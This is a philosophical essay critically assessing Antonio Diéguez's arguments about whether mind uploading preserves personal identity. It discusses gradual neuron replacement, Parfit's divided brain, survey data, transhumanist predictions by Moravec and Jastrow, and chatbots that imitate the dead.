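According to the first premise, which philosophers call token identity, a particular headache is a particular event in a particular brain. The argument is sound as far as step 3, if step 3 means only that the machine's headache and Carmen's are two headaches. The problem is step 4. Carmen's headaches on Monday and Tuesday are also two events in her brain, so by the same reasoning the woman who woke up on Tuesday would not be the woman who went to bed on Monday. Her brain states change from one second to the next, and nobody thinks that this alone kills her.

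Diéguez could answer that both headaches occur in one brain, whereas the machine is a different system. That would stop the argument from proving too much, but the answer relies entirely on the brain being the same, so he has gone back to the bodily account. Moravec and Kurzweil deny that a person has to keep the same brain, and token identity gives them no reason to reconsider. It does show that two machines running Carmen's file would have two minds, however closely those minds matched.

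### Replacing a brain one per cent at a time

In the fourth case, the clinic gradually replaces Carmen's neurons with chips that do the same job. Chalmers imagines replacing one per cent of the brain each month for a hundred months. After the first month, the patient is surely still the same person. If the patient each month is the same person as the month before, then the patient at the end is the person who came in. Anyone who denies this has to say that Carmen stopped existing in a particular month. Since the clinic could go more slowly, they may also have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person.

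Diéguez applies his comparison with hair loss here too. He says gradual uploading might change Carmen's mental processes little by little until the result could no longer count as having inherited her mind.

The comparison does expose a weakness in Chalmers's argument. Small changes can add up, so a series of steps can be harmful even if each step is harmless. Similarly, some people are bald even though there is no sharp boundary between hairy and bald. Chalmers grants that an opponent could say survival comes in degrees, so that the procedure kills Carmen slowly. But he finds this counterintuitive, and asks whether the everyday replacement of matter in our brains would then be slowly killing us too.

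However, Diéguez can show that Carmen is lost only if something diminishes at each step, as the number of hairs does. In his example, her mental traits diminish. But he has agreed to suppose that the technology works, and a chip that does exactly what the neuron did would leave her memory and character unchanged. After a hundred months, she would still dread flying. She would have steadily lost only living tissue, which matters on the bodily account but not on the psychological one. So the comparison shows that a loss could happen without a sharp boundary, but not whether one does happen.

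Asla has a more promising objection. Defenders of gradual uploading often compare it to the normal turnover of atoms in a living body. He points out that normal turnover leaves the body's larger structures intact, whereas gradual uploading would replace living parts with non-living ones. He adds that this shows only that the analogy fails, not that gradual uploading is impossible. His objection also weakens Chalmers's question about everyday replacement, because someone can hold that swapping atoms within a neuron is harmless but swapping the neuron for a chip is not.

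Chalmers has another argument for gradual uploading. If Carmen stays conscious throughout and no replacement interrupts her consciousness, one stream of consciousness runs from beginning to end, which he considers an extremely strong reason to say that she survives. He then imagines speeding up the procedure. If she can survive it over months, it is hard to see why she could not survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. The limit is a destructive upload that replaces the whole brain at once.

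He thinks the last step is the best one to resist. A ship whose owners replace its planks over the years is plausibly the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new one, so perhaps identity depends on the intermediate stages. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* supports gradual uploading on similar grounds by appealing to immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states produce its later ones. Carmen's brain still produces its own next state when it is half replaced, but when the clinic scans and rebuilds her, a scanner and a stored file come between one state and the next. Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival. He leans towards optimism about the destructive kind too, but says he would hesitate before undergoing it.

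### The self as a life project

On the narrative account, the machine is Carmen if it can tell a coherent story that connects its present with her past. Diéguez doubts that it could, largely because of Ortega's idea of life as a project. For Ortega, nobody is born with a finished self, and people have to be the novelists of their own lives. Those who lack the imagination may copy someone else's project, but then their lives are inauthentic. Diéguez asks whether a mind in a machine could go on with this work. Even if it could, he thinks it would probably break radically with its earlier project.

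Carmen's plans may well depend on her body. If she meant to spend her old age gardening and walking in the hills, a machine that never ages and has quite different abilities would need new plans. But a radical change of project does not obviously end a person. In a passage Diéguez quotes, Ortega himself says that the self undergoes changes we do not choose, which are sometimes radical. People emigrate, lose the use of their legs or leave a religious order, and they can usually tell a story that includes both halves of their lives. Carmen would find it unusually easy to begin such a story, since she chose the clinic herself and could remember why.

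Diéguez supports his doubt with the example of a man who dealt drugs in his youth, then reformed, started a family and became a respectable citizen. People tend to say he is no longer the same person, at least in the sense that he should not now have to answer for those crimes. If even this change breaks the continuity of a person's life story, turning into a machine surely would too.

The example seems to prove the opposite. Leniency towards the reformed man makes sense only because he is the one who sold the drugs. If the dealer had ceased to exist, there would be nobody to forgive, because the respectable citizen would never have sold drugs. So the dealer is numerically the same person after his transformation, however much his story changed. According to Walker, if the law treated a replica as a new person, a murderer could step into a replicating machine and the man who came out would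 be free to go.

The narrative account also faces a difficulty that Diéguez raises only against the psychological account. The machines in Málaga and Bilbao could both tell the same coherent life story, beginning with the same childhood, so having such a story cannot be enough to make either of them Carmen.

### Counting accounts and counting philosophers

In the abstract of his 2022 paper, Diéguez says that uploading would not preserve personal identity on most philosophical conceptions of it, and that only very limited positions allow that it would. In the paper itself, however, three accounts rule out survival and four leave room for it, though he has doubts about three of those four. He may be counting a doubtful "possibly" as a "no", but he doesn't say so.

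Two of the three accounts that count against uploading also overlap. Anyone who requires both bodily and psychological continuity already requires bodily continuity, and Diéguez himself says that many supporters of the bodily account really hold the combined one. In a footnote he sets aside an eighth view, on which other people's recognition partly constitutes who someone is. Its defenders think an upload could succeed if society accepted it. Including that view and merging the two bodily ones would give two accounts against uploading and five that leave room for it.

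Such totals depend heavily on how one divides up the possibilities. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, sorts them by what an uploaded person would be, such as an immaterial soul, a computer or a pattern, which produces a different list. The conclusion of Diéguez's paper is more careful than the abstract, and his analysis supports it. He concludes that the preservation of identity is highly problematic on the main accounts, and that even the favourable ones allow cases in which it would be very questionable.

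Most philosophers who answered a question about uploading in the 2020 PhilPapers survey sided with Diéguez. Of about a thousand respondents, 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 28 per cent towards survival. Yet the psychological view was the most popular account of personal identity, with 44 per cent, against 19 per cent for the biological view. Chalmers cites the 2009 survey, which had no question about uploading but included one about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. Among those who favoured a psychological view of identity, 67 per cent called this survival and 22 per cent called it death.

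Some of those who chose death may have doubted that the emulation would be conscious, which the short question did not specify. In the same survey, only 39 per cent thought that some future AI systems would be conscious. Respondents also viewed the teletransporter, which produces a living body, more favourably than uploading, with 40 per cent calling it death and 35 per cent survival. So the majority against uploading probably includes people who object to the machine itself, an objection Diéguez had set aside for the sake of argument.

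## Why some would upload anyway, and how the idea is tied to AI

Even if Carmen accepts that the machine would be someone else, she might still sign the clinic's form. Near the end of the 2022 paper, Diéguez considers several reasons for uploading that do not require the uploaded mind to be the same person, but he finds none of them persuasive. His 2001 article discusses a different reason, which is that machines will soon surpass human beings, so people had better become machines.

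### Parfit's divided brain

Parfit denies that Carmen should care about identity, as long as her psychology continues. He argues for this with an operation that the philosopher David Wiggins had imagined. Suppose that either half of Carmen's brain could support her whole mental life. As Parfit sets it out in *The Unimportance of Identity*, the argument then runs:

1. People have survived strokes and injuries that cost them the use of half their brain.
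2. If surgeons moved Carmen's whole brain into a new body, she would survive in that body.
3. So if they destroyed half of her brain and transplanted the other half, she would survive too.
4. Now suppose they transplant both halves, into two bodies. Two women wake up, and each is related to Carmen exactly as the single survivor was in step 3.
5. Two different women cannot both be Carmen, and nothing makes one of them Carmen rather than the other. So neither is.
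6. But Carmen's relation to each of them contains everything that made step 3 a case of survival worth having.
7. So Carmen can have what matters in survival even though nobody alive afterwards is Carmen.

Parfit compares the double operation to the birth of triplets. In his example, all children in a community are twins, and a child who loses its twin suffers lasting harm, so everyone thinks it vital to have a twin. When triplets are born, none of them, strictly speaking, has a twin, but only because each has two siblings, and their parents have no reason to grieve.

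Diéguez replies that few people have been convinced. He adds that some critics think the divided person has disappeared and two new individuals have taken her place.

Neither remark is an argument against Parfit. The number of philosophers a case has persuaded doesn't show whether he is right about it, and he already accepts in step 5 that the divided person is gone. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, Parfit writes that he would have ceased to exist, but that this way of ceasing to exist would be about as good, or as bad, as ordinary survival.

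A critic has to attack step 6, for instance by saying that what Carmen valued in step 3 was that the survivor would be her. Brueckner complained that Parfit had assumed what he was trying to prove. Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, denied this and repeated that a person's relation to each of two survivors is intrinsically the same as the relation to a single survivor. That leaves some room for dispute, because things that are not intrinsic can matter a great deal. A runner's time is the same whether or not a rival ties with her, but she wins outright only if there is no tie. Still, it is hard to believe that a second survivor in the next ward could be as bad for Carmen as dying, and Diéguez doesn't address this difficulty, though he needed to.

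He could have given a better reply, which is that both survivors have half of a living brain, so the case alone does not show that a person could survive in a machine. Parfit also needs to claim that the cause of psychological continuity hardly matters. He supports this by imagining a patient whose brain cells all have a fatal defect. Surgeons could replace them with healthy replicas a hundredth at a time, or remove all the old cells before inserting the new ones. Anyone who thinks a person needs the same brain must say that the patient survives the first method and dies in the second, although both leave the patient with the same new cells. Parfit does not think the order of replacement could matter that much. But all his replacement cells are organic, so a critic who thinks survival requires living tissue can accept the example and still refuse to upload.

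Parfit's view also offers believers in digital immortality less than it seems to. If identity is unimportant, Carmen has less reason to fear being destroyed and copied, but also less to gain from living forever. Parfit says that ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and having a replica, and that accepting this may weaken people's concern for their own future.

### A copy for the people left behind

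Carmen might upload for her brother's sake. Even if the copy were not Carmen, it might keep some of her valuable qualities, or do some of what she used to do for the people she loves. Diéguez credits the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider with a detailed discussion of this possibility. He doubts that many people would upload for such reasons, because the being with those qualities would not be the person who had them. He concedes that only empirical studies could settle the matter, once the technology existed.

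Much would depend on what the patient had to give up. A healthy woman of forty who entered a destructive scanner for her children's sake would replace their mother with a copy. Carmen is incurably ill, so if she waited until her last week, she would lose only a few days, and people make larger sacrifices than that for their families. If the clinic could copy her brain without destroying it, she would not have to lose anything. But the copy's interests also count. It would be conscious, and it would wake up having to console a grieving man. It would remember signing the form, but on the view Carmen has accepted, it would be a different person from the one who signed.

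Walker's distinction between type and token gives her another reason to upload. She would be gone, like Diéguez's burnt printout, but the type would survive. Walker argues that this can be a good exchange. He imagines aliens who offer him either a lost play in Shakespeare's own hand, with the last two pages missing, or a complete copy by an assistant, and he would take the copy. An uploaded person would also have backups, so the destruction of her robot body would be a small inconvenience, and she could add memory and processing power as people now do with computers.

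Diéguez doubts that the exchange is worth making, and the literary examples do make it look easier than it is. A story exists for its readers, who lose nothing when one printout burns. Unlike Carmen, the printout has no interests of its own. The comparison supports the idea that other people could go on enjoying her company, which again benefits them.

Diéguez's last case is someone who regards the future machine as his true self and his present self as an inauthentic precursor. Such a person might accept losing his identity in order to become who he really wants to be. Diéguez does not rule this out, but says it would still be the closest thing to a death. He could have gone further, because the description is close to incoherent. I can become who I want to be only if I still exist at the end. Otherwise, a successor I admire has replaced me. A person may be willing to die for that, as some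 parents are for their children, but it is a mistake to call it self-fulfilment.

### Joining the machines to keep up with them

All these reasons assume that Carmen is free to stay as she is. The writers Diéguez discusses in the 2001 article thought people would soon have little choice. Robert Jastrow, a professor of astronomy and geology at Columbia University, predicted in 1981 that computers would match human intelligence by 1995. He thought people and computers would at first live in symbiosis, with computers meeting social and economic needs and people maintaining and reproducing the computers. Once the computers were far more intelligent, they would no longer need people. The only solution he saw was to transfer human minds into machines, which would also make those minds immortal.

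Moravec reached a similar conclusion in the 1980s. He expected robots to inherit the universe as humanity's "mind children", and proposed that people escape extinction by moving their minds into mechanical bodies. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, also wanted people to become computers and overcome death. To prevent overpopulation, he suggested making people smaller or sending them to live in space.

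Diéguez calls this technological millenarianism. Millenarians believe that history is about to end and a new, perfected age to begin. In Moravec's version, robot factories spread across the asteroids, computers resurrect the dead, and the universe may turn into a single thinking entity. Diéguez objects that people who expect such an age can justify almost any sacrifice to bring it about, and he thinks this explains why these authors seem untroubled by the suffering they foresee. He also points out that millenarians have been announcing the end for more than a thousand years. Jastrow's prediction for 1995 did not come true. Moravec had thought human-level robots by that year improbable but not impossible, and by 2000 he was predicting robots as clever as lizards by 2010 and cleverer than people before 2050.

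Jastrow was wrong about the date, but less wrong about machines. By 2026 AI systems outdo most people at a great deal of intellectual work, and Moravec's 2050 no longer looks absurd. Uploading has made no comparable progress. This is a problem for anyone who wants to upload to keep up with AI, which is already here and improving much faster than brain emulation. A faithful copy of Carmen might also run faster than Carmen, but it would be no cleverer. To compete with AI, she would need extensive alterations, which would make it even less clear that she had survived.

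Diéguez also disputes that there would be a competition. For robots to drive out human beings, he says, three conditions would have to hold:

- They would have to be able and willing to preserve and reproduce themselves.
- They would have to meet their needs without human help.
- They would have to need largely the same resources as people.

He says that Moravec takes the first two for granted and never discusses the last. Diéguez then applies a standard model from ecology, the Lotka–Volterra model of competition between species. Let K₁ be the number of people the environment could support without robots, and K₂ the number of robots it could support without people. Let α₁₂ measure how much one robot reduces the room for people, compared with one additional person, and let α₂₁ measure how much one person reduces the room for robots, compared with one additional robot. Robots then displace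 people only if

α₁₂ > K₁/K₂ and α₂₁ < K₂/K₁.

Suppose the Earth could support ten billion people or a hundred billion robots. Robots would win if each robot took up more than a tenth as much of the room for people as an additional person would, and each person took up less of the room for robots than ten additional robots would. If the first fraction were only a fiftieth, both populations would last. These conditions do not depend on how fast the robots multiply. Diéguez argues that nobody knows these values, so Moravec cannot claim to know the outcome. He adds that very advanced robots would probably need different resources from ours, and might prefer to leave a planet whose oxygen and water vapour corrode them.

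The model is a fair reply to Moravec's confidence, but it isn't reassuring, because displacement remains a possible result. The guess about resources has not held up so far either, because the data centres that run today's AI need land, electricity and water, as people do. But they use these resources on behalf of their owners, so for now the competition is among human beings.

Diéguez was also wrong to think that machines specialised in particular tasks were considerably more likely than versatile ones, if only because they would be more profitable. Most working robots are still specialised, but a single software model can now write programs, prove theorems, translate and answer medical questions, and companies make money by selling it for all these purposes. Diéguez still held something like his old view in his 2021 book. According to Moreno Sarmiento (2023), in *Transhumanismo tecnocientífico,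 ¿un nuevo metarrelato?*, he described existing AI there as competent only at very specific tasks, and doubted that even a general intelligence would develop self-awareness or a will of its own. Versatile models do not settle that doubt. His 2001 argument did not depend on specialisation either, since he went on to suppose that robots would be versatile and argued that they still might not displace anyone.

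### Moravec's imitator and chatbots of the dead

One of Moravec's proposals now sounds less like science fiction than the others. In it, a computer accompanies its owner throughout life and learns to simulate everything he is and does. When he dies, it takes his place, and according to Moravec nobody suffers from the loss. Diéguez reports this with evident irony.

Chatbots that imitate the dead are a crude version of the same idea. In *Inmortalidad digital*, Ferrández (2025) retells the ancient story of Artemisia, who drank the ashes of her husband Mausolus in her grief. Ferrández writes that today Artemisia could turn him into a chatbot, or he could have trained one himself before he died by giving it enormous amounts of private information. She thinks the companies that offer these chatbots are trying to replace the irreplaceable. Moravec considered it a benefit to spare survivors their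 loss, but Ferrández considers it harmful because, after enough time with the digital Mausolus, Artemisia would no longer know whom to mourn.

A chatbot learns from what a person wrote and said, and produces the kind of thing they would have written or said next. It does not reproduce the organisation of their brain, so even someone who accepts Chalmers's principle has no reason to think that it shares their experiences. Moravec's lifelong imitator has the same weakness, because it too learns only from outward behaviour, which very different internal workings can produce. Of all Moravec's routes to immortality, the imitator has the weakest claim to be an upload, although it is the one that technology has come closest to achieving.

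Such chatbots also weaken the case for uploading oneself for the sake of others. If the copy matters only for what it does for Carmen's brother, a good enough imitation would serve, and nobody would need to scan her brain. He might insist on a conscious companion who really remembered their childhood, but then he would probably also want that companion to be his sister.

### Who gains from the promise

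In the 2020 article, Diéguez argues that transhumanism works as an ideology, a set of ideas that makes certain policies and interests look legitimate. He starts from the French thinker Bruno Latour, who wrote that ruling elites have given up on progress for everyone and want only to get themselves to safety. Diéguez says transhumanism hides this with the message that the general public can escape too, and that Mars, the cyborg body and immortality in a computer will be within reach of anyone who bets on the right future. He calls it a desperate escape for a few and a smokescreen for the rest. Speaking to Cobos (2019), he described transhumanism as a rather extreme consequence of a capitalist and neoliberal mentality that turns the body into one more object of consumption.

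Diéguez thinks the promise of uploading distracts people from more pressing problems. In 2001 he listed dependence on computers for important decisions and the blurring of responsibility for what they do. In 2025 he spoke to Catalán about privacy, the use of authors' work to train AI without permission, and the risk of leaving the future to a few executives in Silicon Valley. These are real concerns, but he offers no evidence that anyone has neglected them because of uploading.

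Even if he is right about all this, it does not follow that uploading would fail, since people with an interest in a claim can still be right. Diéguez himself thinks there are good philosophical reasons for regulators to classify ageing as a disease, even though companies would profit enormously from that. In 2001 he suspected AI researchers of making grand predictions to attract funding, but said that their claims deserved examination in their own right. Motives matter mainly when the public has to take someone's word. If the head of a company says that uploading is twenty years away, his need for investors is a reason to discount the date. But anyone can check Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons, whoever stands to profit from its conclusion.

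Recent statements from the industry only partly fit the charge. Ray Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*, and he expects the merger by 2045. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which needs a great deal of capital, but he doesn't expect uploading soon. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year as Kurzweil's book, he wrote that uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but probably lies beyond the first five to ten years of powerful AI.

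Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, is more hopeful. SelfAwarePatterns' *Mind uploading and continuity* (2025) reports his view that it should soon be possible to link two brains, and that this might avoid the problem of continuity. The blogger is not sure it would work as Hodak imagines, but suggests that a biological mind linked to its copy might experience both sides. Decades ago, Moravec had the similar idea of placing a computer in the corpus callosum (the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain), where it would take over more and more functions as its owner aged. If the link really produced a single mind, the death of the biological part might resemble the loss of half a brain, which people do survive. Diéguez's comparison with a separate copy would then no longer apply, although his doubts about consciousness in a machine would remain. Hodak's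 commercial interest in brain implants is a reason to be cautious about his forecast, but it is not an objection to the idea.

Diéguez made a related complaint about Bostrom, telling Catalán it was curious that the same person often defends both extremes. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that a superintelligent AI would be almost impossible to control and could well cause human extinction, while in *Deep Utopia* he describes something like paradise on Earth. But by Diéguez's own account, the paradise depends on first aligning AI with human ethics, so Bostrom can warn of extinction if alignment fails and describe a paradise if it succeeds without contradicting himself.
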